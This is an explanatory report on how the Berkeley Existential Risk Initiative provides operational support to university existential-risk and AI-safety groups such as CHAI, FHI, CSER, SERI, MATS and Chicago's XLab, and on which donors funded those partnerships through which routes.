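# BERI's partnerships with university existential-risk groups beyond CHAI, and who paid for them

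## How BERI helps university groups, and where its money comes from

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives free operational help to university research groups studying existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Most of the groups work on artificial intelligence. BERI hires people for them, buys equipment and software, and pays bills that their universities would pay slowly or not at all. The groups remain part of their universities.

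Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Elizabeth Cooper is now executive director, and BERI is already looking for her successor. In 2026 it advertised for a deputy director who should be able to run the charity independently within one to two years. Critch still volunteers as president. BERI's first partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, where Critch has worked as a research scientist. CHAI was also the main early beneficiary of BERI's money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures.

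### Why a university researcher would want an outside charity

Open Philanthropy granted $403,890 for BERI's work with CHAI partly because it had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2017). Bernath, writing as sawyer (2022), later gave examples of this difficulty in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*: hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a monthly software subscription, paying a contractor abroad, and buying from a supplier that the university does not support. BERI's help was partly meant to protect morale, because people lose heart when administration delays a small task they care about for weeks.

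Bernath thought existential-risk researchers were unlikely to face more bureaucracy than those who study global poverty or animal welfare, and asked whether those fields should have their own BERI. Peter Wildeford replied that, within the effective altruism movement, far more of the work on the long-term future happens at universities. If he is right, BERI's niche exists more because of where existential-risk researchers work than because their research is unusual.

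Consider the research assistant. A university would normally have to create a post, get it approved and put the new person on its payroll, and for one month's work that could take longer than the work. With BERI, the professor instead writes to a contact at the charity, by email or on Slack. The duties and skills that BERI lists in its advert for a deputy director give a fair idea of what follows:

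1. BERI's staff look at the budget they keep for that collaboration and check that it can bear the cost.
2. If the professor has nobody in mind, they find candidates and run the hiring round.
3. They decide whether the assistant counts as an employee or as an independent contractor. In California a law known as AB 5 presumes the former unless the hiring party can show otherwise, and a mistake here can be expensive.
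4. They write the agreement, which may have to settle who owns the resulting intellectual property.
5. BERI pays the assistant, who does the work for the professor.

BERI removes the obstacle of the university's hiring process by contracting with the assistant itself. For an assistant in another country, the difficulty moves to steps three and five, because BERI then has to deal with foreign tax and employment rules and international payment systems. It can turn to an "employer of record", a company that formally employs a worker on a client's behalf in a country where the client has no office.

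Cooper, posting as elizabethcooper, recently advertised for a part-time executive research assistant at Jaime Fernández Fisac's Princeton Safe Robotics Laboratory. BERI would hire the assistant for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, for an initial six months, with an extension if fundraising went well. The first term would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000. That is a small amount for a laboratory, but a small job requires almost as much paperwork as a large one.

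Much of the rest is purchasing. *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*, an open call for partners, lists services such as buying equipment, food and software, keeping an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to support research. Bernath also mentioned software engineers, graphic designers, web developers and copy editors. By 2017, BERI had already built web pages and coordinated events for CHAI. BERI also advises groups on compliance, logistics and general operations. It expects its next deputy director to spend about 35% of the working week on direct support of this kind (check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements, purchases) and another 15% on finance.

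### What collaborators reported in 2022

In January 2022 BERI sent a survey to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time, and 28 replied. On average, they reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise. Another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondents' own time and effort. The remaining tenth or so would have gone just as well without BERI. Respondents also reported that BERI had made an average of 1% of projects slower or more difficult. Of the 23 who answered that question, 22 said none and one said 20%.

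I would not lean hard on the 35%.

BERI points out that the average gives every respondent equal weight, however many projects each had. Suppose one researcher had twenty projects that would all have gone ahead anyway, and another had a single project that would not. The survey's method gives 50%, while the true share is one in twenty-one, or about 5%. The survey's average could just as easily be too low, and the published answers aren't enough to tell which.

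BERI also chose the sample. It favoured people it had helped recently, 47 of them in 2021, and added some it had worked with especially closely before. Thirty people did not answer, and they may have been less enthusiastic or just busy. Those who did answer were judging a free service at the request of the charity that provides it, although anonymity must have made criticism easier. Nobody checked the answers against a comparison group.

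Even so, the 54% deserves somewhat more trust than the 35%, because a researcher who has dealt with both BERI and a university finance office can tell which was quicker, but can only guess whether a project would have died without help. The written comments are also mostly about speed and ease. One respondent praised BERI's help with processes that are "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". One of the few complaints came from a person who found the advice good about 90% of the time but sometimes wished they had followed their own intuition. Another respondent lost BERI's support on leaving an organisation. BERI's help goes to the group, so a researcher who moves cannot count on keeping it.

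### Collaborations, sponsored projects and grants

BERI has grown a lot since that survey. Cooper reported more than 115 active collaborations across 15 countries in 2026, and over $8.26 million in grants in 2025. On its home page, BERI claims more than 150 "groups and projects" since 2017 and over $33 million in programme spending. These totals include other kinds of work, so they are a poor measure of its university partnerships.

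In a university collaboration, the group already has a legal home, and BERI works alongside it. If BERI closed, the group would still exist but would buy things more slowly. In fiscal sponsorship, BERI is the legal home for a project that has no charity of its own. It receives donations for the project and is responsible for how they are spent. A sponsored project that lost BERI would need another sponsor, or its own charity, before it could take such donations again.

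Grant records do not always make the difference clear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, publishes the name of the charity that receives each grant. It lists BERI as the recipient for university work under labels such as "BERI-CHAI Collaboration", but also for the ILINA Program and GreenEarth, which appear under their own names. The label helps tell them apart but is not always reliable, since in 2026 SFF listed the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory under its own name, with BERI as the recipient.

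BERI's old grants programme worked differently, by giving money to other organisations. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI announced the programme in September 2017 with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to align AI with human interests, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. In December, Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave the programme about $5 million. The next month, the programme awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, towards a permanent venue.

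In 2019 BERI handed over most of this grantmaking. About $2 million from the programme, which also came from Tallinn, went to start SFF, while BERI kept the smaller grants to individuals that were part of its collaborations. Tallinn's $5 million reached BERI's accounts, but it was for grants to other organisations, so counting it towards the cost of helping university groups would greatly overstate his share.

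### The donors and their terms

Tallinn and Open Philanthropy are the two largest donors that BERI names. By July 2022, Tallinn had given over $7 million and Open Philanthropy over $3.3 million, according to the EA Forum. Others, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, gave smaller sums. On its *Transparency* page, which lists donors and official documents, BERI names donors only with their explicit permission and combines the rest into a total for each year. When a gift comes through a donor-advised fund (an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor directs gifts), tax filings name the sponsor, but BERI's page may name the person who advised the gift.

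Donors can earmark a grant to BERI for a named partner or project, or give general support, which BERI may spend on any of its work. They can also fund a partner through its university. In the second half of 2020, for example, SFF listed $779,000 from Tallinn for CHAI, payable to the UC Berkeley Foundation. A year later it listed $248,000 from Tallinn and $250,000 from McCaleb for the "BERI-CHAI Collaboration", payable to BERI. The later grants also supported CHAI, but they could be used for the quick hires and purchases that universities find hard.

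Money earmarked for one group can also help others. Open Philanthropy meant its 2017 grant for CHAI to support BERI's core staff as well, who might later work with other "clients". General support is even harder to trace to particular groups. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations, plainly with partners beyond CHAI, but without naming them. Counting only earmarked grants will therefore miss some of what Open Philanthropy paid towards these partnerships.

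Tallinn's later gifts mostly came through SFF, where charities apply and a panel of "recommenders" studies the applications. For each application, a recommender enters a marginal value function, a curve estimating how much good each further dollar would do, and revises it in discussion with the others. The funders enter similar curves for the value of letting each recommender allocate their money. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money and calculates grant amounts, which the funders can adjust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains that the system tends to favour an application that excites at least one recommender over one that they all mildly like. Any recommender can veto the round's public endorsement of a grant, but the funder can still make the grant.

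BERI has benefited from this tilt. The 2024 round had three panels (the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks) and a "synthetic" recommender that averaged everyone's curves. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts BERI's general support at $126,000: $85,000 from the Freedom track, $41,000 from the synthetic recommender and nothing from the Main or Fairness tracks.

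Critch founded BERI, and he also set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its method. This overlap doesn't prove that SFF favoured BERI, since the recommenders change regularly and SFF describes them as independent, but BERI already had a connection to this donor when it applied.

Until 2026, SFF's grants to BERI were largely Tallinn's money, with smaller amounts from McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute. That year Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Good Ventures, joined Tallinn as a funder. SFF recommended about $3.0 million for BERI in 2026, excluding pledges to match other donations. Of this, $549,000 is general support ($328,000 from Moskovitz and $221,000 from Tallinn), and the rest is for named groups and projects. Because Moskovitz's fortune is also behind Open Philanthropy, his money now reaches BERI by both routes, and a grant's route no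 longer identifies the donor.

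## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied big questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risk and the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project, and it lasted until April 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an interdisciplinary centre at Cambridge University that studies threats from AI, biology and environmental damage. Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, so Tallinn's donations to CSER support a centre he helped create.

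*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's own researchers, calls FHI and CSER sibling institutes. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. Both institutes worked with BERI, but on very different scales.

### What BERI did for them

In its first year, BERI applied to Open Philanthropy for funding. *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* named FHI alongside CHAI among the organisations BERI expected to support over the next year, and mentioned a few small projects in development with Oxford. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's director of research, was more cautious, hoping that Oxford might benefit too as BERI's capacity grew.

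That application's budget had three parts, each covering 18 months. BERI requested $162,490 for its core operations, $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI, and, as a "stretch" goal, $245,810 for additional work, some of which could be with researchers outside CHAI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant covered exactly the first two parts. It left out the part most likely to reach FHI, although BERI's core staff could also have helped FHI.

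According to the application, BERI wanted to hire a machine learning engineer, a Python developer, an illustrator, an event coordinator and someone to typeset papers. These contractors would work for CHAI first, and BERI hoped to offer many of them to other researchers once it had the money. The event coordinator would have covered only the San Francisco Bay Area, so would have been of little use to a group in Oxford.

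By 2021 each institute had a named collaboration with BERI that received its own donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described this money only as general support for the collaborations, without saying whom BERI would hire, what it would buy or which events it would run. BERI's annual reports for 2020 to 2023 are the most likely place to find these details. Its 2022 survey doesn't provide them, because BERI did not separate the answers by partner.

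### The same donors, two routes

The donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) rounds sometimes paid BERI and sometimes paid the universities. The table combines the early 2021 round with two earlier ones, taken from *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) and *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The amounts are recommendations, and SFF warned each time that some grants might fall through if they were too difficult to arrange.

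| Round | Purpose | Donor | Paid to | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | CSER | SFF | Cambridge in America | $50,000 |
| Late 2019 | CSER | Tallinn | Cambridge in America | $20,000 |
| Late 2020 | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | SFF | University of Oxford | $218,000 |
| Late 2020 | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | Tallinn | University of Oxford | $30,000 |
| Early 2021 | BERI-FHI Collaboration | Tallinn | BERI | $478,000 |
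| Early 2021 | BERI-FHI Collaboration | McCaleb | BERI | $17,000 |
| Early 2021 | Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart | Tallinn | BERI | $253,000 |
| Early 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI | McCaleb | BERI | $17,000 |
| Early 2021 | BERI-CSER Collaboration | Tallinn | BERI | $37,000 |
| Early 2021 | CSER | Tallinn | Cambridge in America | $145,000 |

Excluding the AI governance work, BERI received $495,000 of the money for FHI, about two-thirds, and Oxford received $248,000. BERI received only about 15% of the money for CSER, or $37,000, while $215,000 went to Cambridge in America, a US charity that takes donations for the university. Tallinn was evidently willing to send large sums through Cambridge, since in the same 2021 round he gave $1 million to David Krueger's research group there, also through Cambridge in America.

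FHI's trouble with its university may be one reason for the difference. According to Sandberg, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Donations to BERI did not need the faculty's acceptance because they did not go to Oxford, and BERI could still hire people to work with FHI's researchers. The timing fits, but it does not prove that Tallinn and McCaleb chose BERI for this reason. The freeze also cannot have stopped all new money, because Open Philanthropy made a large grant to FHI through the university in 2021.

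These sums are easy to miscount. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts SFF's support for FHI at nearly $250,000 by July 2022. That matches the $248,000 that went to Oxford in late 2020, so it seems to leave out the BERI-FHI money, which was twice as much. Tallinn's $20,000 for CSER, which did not go through BERI, may not have reached Cambridge until early 2020, so a gift of that size in that year's records may be the same one. The grants SFF made in its own name are also not fully separate from Tallinn's, since he provided its starting money.

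The AI governance money should be counted separately. FHI launched its Governance of AI Program in 2017 under Allan Dafoe, and it became the institute's largest team. Trager and Barnhart joined in 2020 as visiting senior researchers (GovAI 2020). In 2021 the team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. SFF still listed the team under FHI in early 2021. Tallinn's $253,000 was for Trager and Barnhart's work "in collaboration with GovAI", so it was tied to two people and their subject more than to FHI. Counting this money and McCaleb's $17,000 as support for FHI raises BERI's total for the institute from $495,000 to $765,000. The lower figure is the better measure of what donors gave for BERI's work with FHI itself.

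### What a donor gains and loses by paying BERI

When a donor gave money to FHI through Oxford, the university had to approve the gift, and the Faculty of Philosophy then had to put it into an account that FHI could use. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails for this second step on a single small grant, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The administrator jokingly proposed "the Oxford" as a unit of work equal to reading and writing 308 emails.

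If the donor paid BERI instead, the money would go into the budget for the BERI-FHI collaboration, and FHI's researchers could ask BERI to spend it. BERI could also change what it planned to buy. In its 2017 application, BERI said it intended to be "quite flexible" in moving money between roles within a collaboration.

The two routes differ most in hiring. In 2017, BERI tried people out on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them larger ones. FHI could not easily do this because firing people at Oxford was, in Sandberg's words, "basically impossible". It instead offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. With BERI, a disappointing hire would cost the donor a couple of months' pay, and new hires would not need approval from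 a panel of philosophers.

BERI, which is based in California, can pay contractors to write software for an institute or design its website, but it is harder to build a research career that way, and BERI cannot create a post at Oxford or award a degree. Much of what FHI most wanted depended on such posts and degrees. Its Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, let young researchers spend two years at the institute, and its doctoral scholarships were for students at the university. This may be why SFF and Tallinn paid Oxford for the scholars in late 2020, even though Tallinn was also giving BERI $247,000 in general support in the same round.

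A donor who gives to BERI also loses whatever influence the money might have had inside the university. Large gifts for a research group give a faculty some reason to keep the group going, but only if the faculty receives the money, and BERI holds it in California. I would not put too much weight on this, because FHI's faculty closed it even though it had brought in the largest donation in the faculty's history.

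BERI's advantage was that it could spend money quickly. American donors had little need of it to send money across the Atlantic. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Support FHI* page directed them to Americans for Oxford, a charity that takes donations for the university, and Cambridge in America takes donations for CSER.

### Open Philanthropy paid FHI directly

Open Philanthropy's grants page for FHI lists eight grants totaling about $20.4 million, roughly forty times what Tallinn and McCaleb gave to the BERI-FHI collaboration in 2021. The first grant was $115,652 for work on biosecurity and pandemics. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy added $1,995,425 in general support, which FHI planned to use mainly for reserves and new staff (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

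The largest award came in July 2018. The Oxford Martin School (2018) announced it as a donation of up to £13.3 million from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, with £6 million committed immediately and more set aside for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes a later version of the award, with a maximum of £13,428,434, of which Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 when it last updated the amount in January 2021. At about $1.22 to the pound, the rate Open Philanthropy used for a 2020 grant to FHI, the full award would have been worth about $16.4 million, so roughly $4 million still depended on successful hiring. Sandberg confirms that much of the grant remained unspent, and blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and then its hiring freeze.

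Open Philanthropy later gave $1,586,224 for new places on the Research Scholars Programme and, in 2021, $3,121,861 over two years, through the university, for FHI's early-career programmes. A further $939,263 was for doctoral positions, according to Good Ventures. Universities are set up to pay salaries and studentships, so a donor giving this much for them had little reason to go through BERI.

The eighth grant on the list fits this explanation poorly. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational expenses and sent it through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a British charity. BERI offers this kind of support, so Open Philanthropy accepted that FHI needed outside administrative help but chose a different charity to provide it. Open Philanthropy also gave the Effective Ventures Foundation £1.5 million (about $1.8 million) for Oxford offices that FHI shared with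 several other organisations. That grant is not among the eight, and only part of it should count as support for FHI.

There is no known Open Philanthropy grant to BERI earmarked for FHI or CSER. Open Philanthropy names the partner when it earmarks money at BERI, as it did for a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, so the absence is some evidence that it made no such grant. BERI could still have spent other Open Philanthropy money on the two institutes, such as a $100,000 general support grant for its services to university groups, which mentioned CHAI but was not limited to it.

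### FHI's closure and the case for outside help

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Under the freeze, the institute lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its life and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The faculty may have had reasons for the freeze that an FHI researcher would not give much weight to.

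Even so, the 2018 award is good evidence for BERI's basic argument. FHI had a donor ready to pay for staff but could not hire fast enough to use the money. Its administrators also worked very long hours, and Bostrom recalled one working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. An outside charity taking over some of the purchases, contracts and reimbursements would plainly have helped FHI.

I doubt that BERI's money could have saved FHI. It could make up for the university's slowness, but it offered little protection if the university no longer wanted the institute. The faculty controlled the jobs of FHI's researchers, and BERI could do nothing about a contract that the faculty declined to renew.

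FHI's members and supporters also tried other ways to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI left the university in 2021, and Sandberg considers it to have been a great success since. FHI's supporters also had a charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, which existed partly to support FHI and joined the British register in November 2020, as OpenCharities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* records. The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* shows an income of £270,351 and spending of £72,821 in the year to March 2022. These figures suggest that raising money outside the university was easier than finding ways to spend it, though a new charity may simply be slow to start.

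A serious objection to all these arrangements is that a research group depends on its university's goodwill but has less reason to earn it if it can get its hiring and purchasing done elsewhere. Sandberg's list of FHI's failures lends support to this objection. He writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would take its messages. University rules can also protect people, for instance by making appointments open to competition, and a professor who can have someone hired at two days' notice may skip that protection.

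He replies that a group needs both. He still recommends shielding unusual researchers from bureaucracy as far as possible, but advises anyone who wants to start another FHI not to ignore institutional politics. He also argues that Oxford's rules sometimes undermined the fairness their defenders would hope for, because requiring conventional academic careers practically blocked FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

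University staff may see an outside charity as a help rather than a rival. When CHAI held its first workshop, outside working hours and at short notice, Berkeley's staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. Gianna Kone, an administrator at the university, said afterwards that an ongoing partner like BERI could fill such gaps. BERI chose this testimonial for a grant application, so it is not a fair sample of administrators' views. But it describes an arrangement that the university knew about and welcomed, and FHI's history suggests that the university's knowledge and support matter at least as much as speed.

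## Stanford, New York University, Chicago and other Berkeley groups

Open Philanthropy earmarked money at BERI for several partners, including a student initiative at Stanford, two groups at Berkeley, a professor at New York University and a summer fellowship in Chicago. A training programme that grew out of the Stanford partnership received more than twice as much as all of these together. No known Open Philanthropy grant to BERI names FHI or CSER.

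### The Stanford summer fellowships

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a collaboration between Stanford faculty and students that began in May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. It is part of the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, lists SERI's activities as conferences, discussion groups, classes and mentored summer fellowships in its profile *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

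BERI helped with the fellowships, in which students spend ten weeks on a research project with a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 in 2021 for the fellows' stipends, so BERI's main job was presumably to pay the fellows. Open Philanthropy gave another $400,000 for the programme in June 2022.

The funders' records give different months for the first grant. Good Ventures dates it to May 2021. Open Philanthropy refers to its "March 2021 support" for the fellowships on its page for the 2022 grant, but to "May 2021 support" for BERI on another page. Perhaps Open Philanthropy approved the grant in March and Good Ventures paid it in May. Yearly totals are the same either way, but anyone merging the two lists could easily count the grant twice.

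The reason the stipends went through BERI is less obvious. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy had already given SERI itself $1.5 million over two years, and Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021) lists student fellowships among the planned uses.

The likeliest reason is that the programme no longer served only Stanford students. SERI accepted only Stanford students in 2020, but in 2021 it ran the programme online and took applicants worldwide. In 2022 it brought fellows to Berkeley for the summer to work on AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, as *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) announced. A university can pay its own students fairly easily, but paying students from elsewhere, some of them abroad, is closer to BERI's regular work. By 2025 the fellowship was again open only to Stanford students, according to the Stanford Existential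 Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*, and Stanford University listed it among its own student funding for summer 2026. Open Philanthropy's known grants to BERI for the fellowship cover only 2021 and 2022, which fits this explanation, though neither funder gives it as the reason.

In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also listed $333,000 from Tallinn and $14,000 from McCaleb for general support of the "BERI-SERI Collaboration". Together with Open Philanthropy's two grants, which totaled $610,000, this comes to $957,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 64% of that and Tallinn about 35%.

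The EA Forum lists $125,000 from SFF for SERI by June 2022 but does not say who received the money. The amount is too small to include Tallinn's $333,000, so it was probably a separate gift, and it may have gone directly to Stanford. If BERI received it, Open Philanthropy's share of the money falls to 56%. Counting what SERI received directly would instead raise the share to about 80%, because of the $1.5 million.

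### From a student programme to a separate charity

In late 2021 BERI and SERI started a second programme, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS. It trains people to do research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of its organisers had already run hackathons and summer programmes for SERI, and Ryan Kidd, a MATS co-founder, had done independent alignment research for SERI.

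In the small first round, students spent two months on an alignment problem under a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave BERI three grants for it, totalling $195,000. The second round took place in Berkeley in the summer of 2022. Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022) advertised it in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* as a way for aspiring researchers to work with established ones. Its mentors included Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth. The program was building a research community in Berkeley, though it still had Stanford's initiative in its name.

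Open Philanthropy then increased its grants rapidly, and from the third round it divided them between BERI and AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people enter the field.

| Round | Date of BERI's grant | To BERI | To AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2021 | $195,000 | none known |
| Second | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | none known |
| Third | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
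| Fourth | June 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
| Winter 2023–24 | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 |
| Total | | $6,320,705 | $3,511,471 |

The amount for the second round is the figure Open Philanthropy gave after an update in January 2023. Good Ventures' records list the grants to BERI for the next three rounds under November 2022, June 2023 and November 2023. Good Ventures does not tie the last of these grants to a particular round, so its place in the table is inferred from its date and the matching grant to AI Safety Support.

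SERI had dropped out by then. In its grants for the fourth round, Open Philanthropy still described a collaboration with SERI, but in November 2023 Good Ventures named AI Safety Support as BERI's partner. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) already called the program "formerly SERI MATS". It reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors in the fourth round, and only 30% of the scholars were students. Open Philanthropy's grants for that round came to about $28,000 per scholar.

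*Financial Transparency*, published by MATS, describes BERI as MATS's fiscal sponsor before 2024. MATS then became a separate charity, MATS Research, and BERI passed it $1.5 million in 2024 and another $450,000 in March 2025. Most of this was probably money that donors had given BERI for MATS, so adding it to the grants in the table would count some dollars twice.

Open Philanthropy now pays MATS directly. After the split it recommended two grants totalling $3,382,029, which exactly matches the $3,000,000 and $382,029 that MATS lists as received in June and November 2024. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, a copy of an entry in the grantmaker's database, puts the next award at $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025. The wiki marks this record as having failed a source check, but MATS's accounts suggest that the figure is right, because they show $11,823,980 received from Coefficient Giving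 in July 2025, within $20 of half the award. In all of 2025, MATS received about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

### Whether MATS counts as a university partnership

Including MATS raises the recorded money for BERI's partnership with SERI from $957,000 to about $7.3 million, and Open Philanthropy's share from 64% to 95%. Counting only grants through June 2023, the date of the last grant that names SERI, the share is 93%. The 95% and 93% shares are somewhat too high because other donors also gave to MATS through BERI, and not all of their gifts can be separated out.

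One argument for the higher figures is that Open Philanthropy itself described four of the five sets of grants as support for BERI's work with SERI, so a total based on the donor's labels would include those four.

But the labels stayed in use after the arrangement they described had ended. MATS must have had no legal home at Stanford, because it needed BERI to receive its donations, and when it outgrew BERI it set up its own charity. By its fourth round, most of its scholars weren't students. It makes more sense to count MATS as a sponsored project and apply the 64% only to the partnership with SERI.

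Whether to count the first round is less clear, because it was a small programme for students, run with SERI by people who knew SERI well. Including its $195,000 raises Open Philanthropy's share only to 70%. Tallinn's 2021 gift was for the whole collaboration, so BERI could have spent some of it on the first round too.

Whether to count MATS matters even more for the total across BERI's partnerships. Without MATS, CHAI and general support, Open Philanthropy's earmarked grants for university groups come to roughly $2.7 million. About $2.1 million of that was for Stanford, Berkeley, New York University and Chicago. Nearly all the rest was for Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for which Open Philanthropy gave $451,571 over two years and, according to the Longterm Wiki, a further $100,000 in March 2022. Smaller sums went to Dylan Hadfield-Menell's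 group, also at MIT, and to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Adding MATS, a training programme that has since left both BERI and Stanford, brings the total to about $9.0 million, of which MATS accounts for 70%.

### Grants divided between BERI and a university

For three projects Open Philanthropy paid BERI and the university at about the same time. The proportions vary a great deal.

| Project | Date | To BERI | To the university | BERI's share |
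|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards, Berkeley | July 2021 | $300,000 | $25,000 | 92% |
| AI standards, Berkeley | April 2022 | $210,000 | $20,000 | 91% |
| AI risk management, Berkeley | February 2024 | $713,000 | $200,000 | 78% |
| InterACT Laboratory, Berkeley | About February 2025 | $59,400 | $775,000 | 7% |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | May 2025 | $136,072 | $244,728 | 36% |

The first three rows concern work linked to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a UC Berkeley research centre separate from CHAI. The grants were for developing AI safety standards and getting them used. These standards are agreed written procedures, for example for testing a system before its release, which companies can adopt voluntarily and governments can later require. The 2024 grants added risk management frameworks, which are broader guides to finding, measuring and reducing a system's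 dangers.

Good Ventures records $300,000 for BERI in July 2021, and its *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2021) lists $25,000 for CLTC's own AI Security Initiative in the same month. Open Philanthropy followed with $210,000 for BERI and $20,000 for CLTC. Its page for the second BERI grant has no date, but Good Ventures dates that grant to April 2022 in its record of the $713,000 grant from February 2024. The first Stanford grant was also $210,000, so the two are easy to confuse. Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2024) records the last grant, $200,000.

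BERI received $1,223,000 over the three years, about five-sixths of the money. Neither funder says how BERI spent it, but a sum that large is unlikely to have gone on software and travel. BERI probably hired people to do the standards work, and the smaller gifts to CLTC probably paid for its own staff's part in it. If so, BERI did much more here than remove small obstacles, and CLTC might not have had the project in this form without it.

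Founders Pledge also funded this partnership. According to Cause IQ, a website that summarises charities' tax filings, it gave $881,000 for BERI's collaborations with CLTC and with CHAI, BERI's original partner, and for "MATS London", a programme that BERI sponsored. The filing doesn't show how much CLTC received, so Open Philanthropy's share of the funding for the standards work is unknown. Its $1,223,000 would be more than half of the two donors' total even if CLTC had received all of the Founders Pledge money.

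Little can be learned from tax records about who pays for BERI. The largest gift listed in the same filing is $4,807,310 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds. MATS has also received gifts from that foundation, and it names Coefficient Giving and SFF among the donors behind them. The foundation's gifts to BERI could therefore be money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn or both.

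### Anca Dragan's laboratory and Samuel Bowman's dataset

The InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley, led by Anca Dragan, studies how AI agents can work with and around people. Dragan has also been on CHAI's faculty, so some of Open Philanthropy's funding for the laboratory could fairly count as support for CHAI's wider circle. A total of BERI's funding beyond CHAI could therefore include or exclude that money.

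Open Philanthropy gave BERI $35,000 for a retreat at which Dragan's group would discuss the risks of advanced AI. The grant's page gives no date, but the grant came after November 2022. A retreat needs a venue, transport and meals, which BERI routinely buys for its partners. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $59,400 to support the laboratory itself, alongside the $775,000 that its *UC Berkeley* (2025) dates to February 2025.

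Berkeley received 93% of the money for the laboratory but less than a fifth of the money for the standards work, probably because the two projects had different expenses. A professor's laboratory is staffed mainly by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, whom the university already employs, and BERI is useful for its remaining expenses. People who write standards do not need a university post, so a charity can hire them just as well.

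Samuel Bowman's project at New York University was smaller still. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI money for Bowman to develop a dataset and accompanying methods for research on aligning language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Longterm Wiki lists the grant as $40,000 over three years after a revision in April 2024, but it doesn't give the original amount, so the revision could have been a cut or an increase. At about $13,000 a year, the grant would not have paid for a full-time researcher. It could have paid contractors to write and label examples, a common cost of building a dataset that involves many small payments. There is no record of a matching grant to a university, so the project seems to have been funded only through BERI.

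### Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, runs a summer fellowship much like SERI's. Undergraduates and graduate students spend ten weeks on campus researching threats from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, as well as pressures such as climate migration that could make those threats worse. In 2025 the university offered fellows $7,500 with free housing and meals, or $9,500 if they lived off campus.

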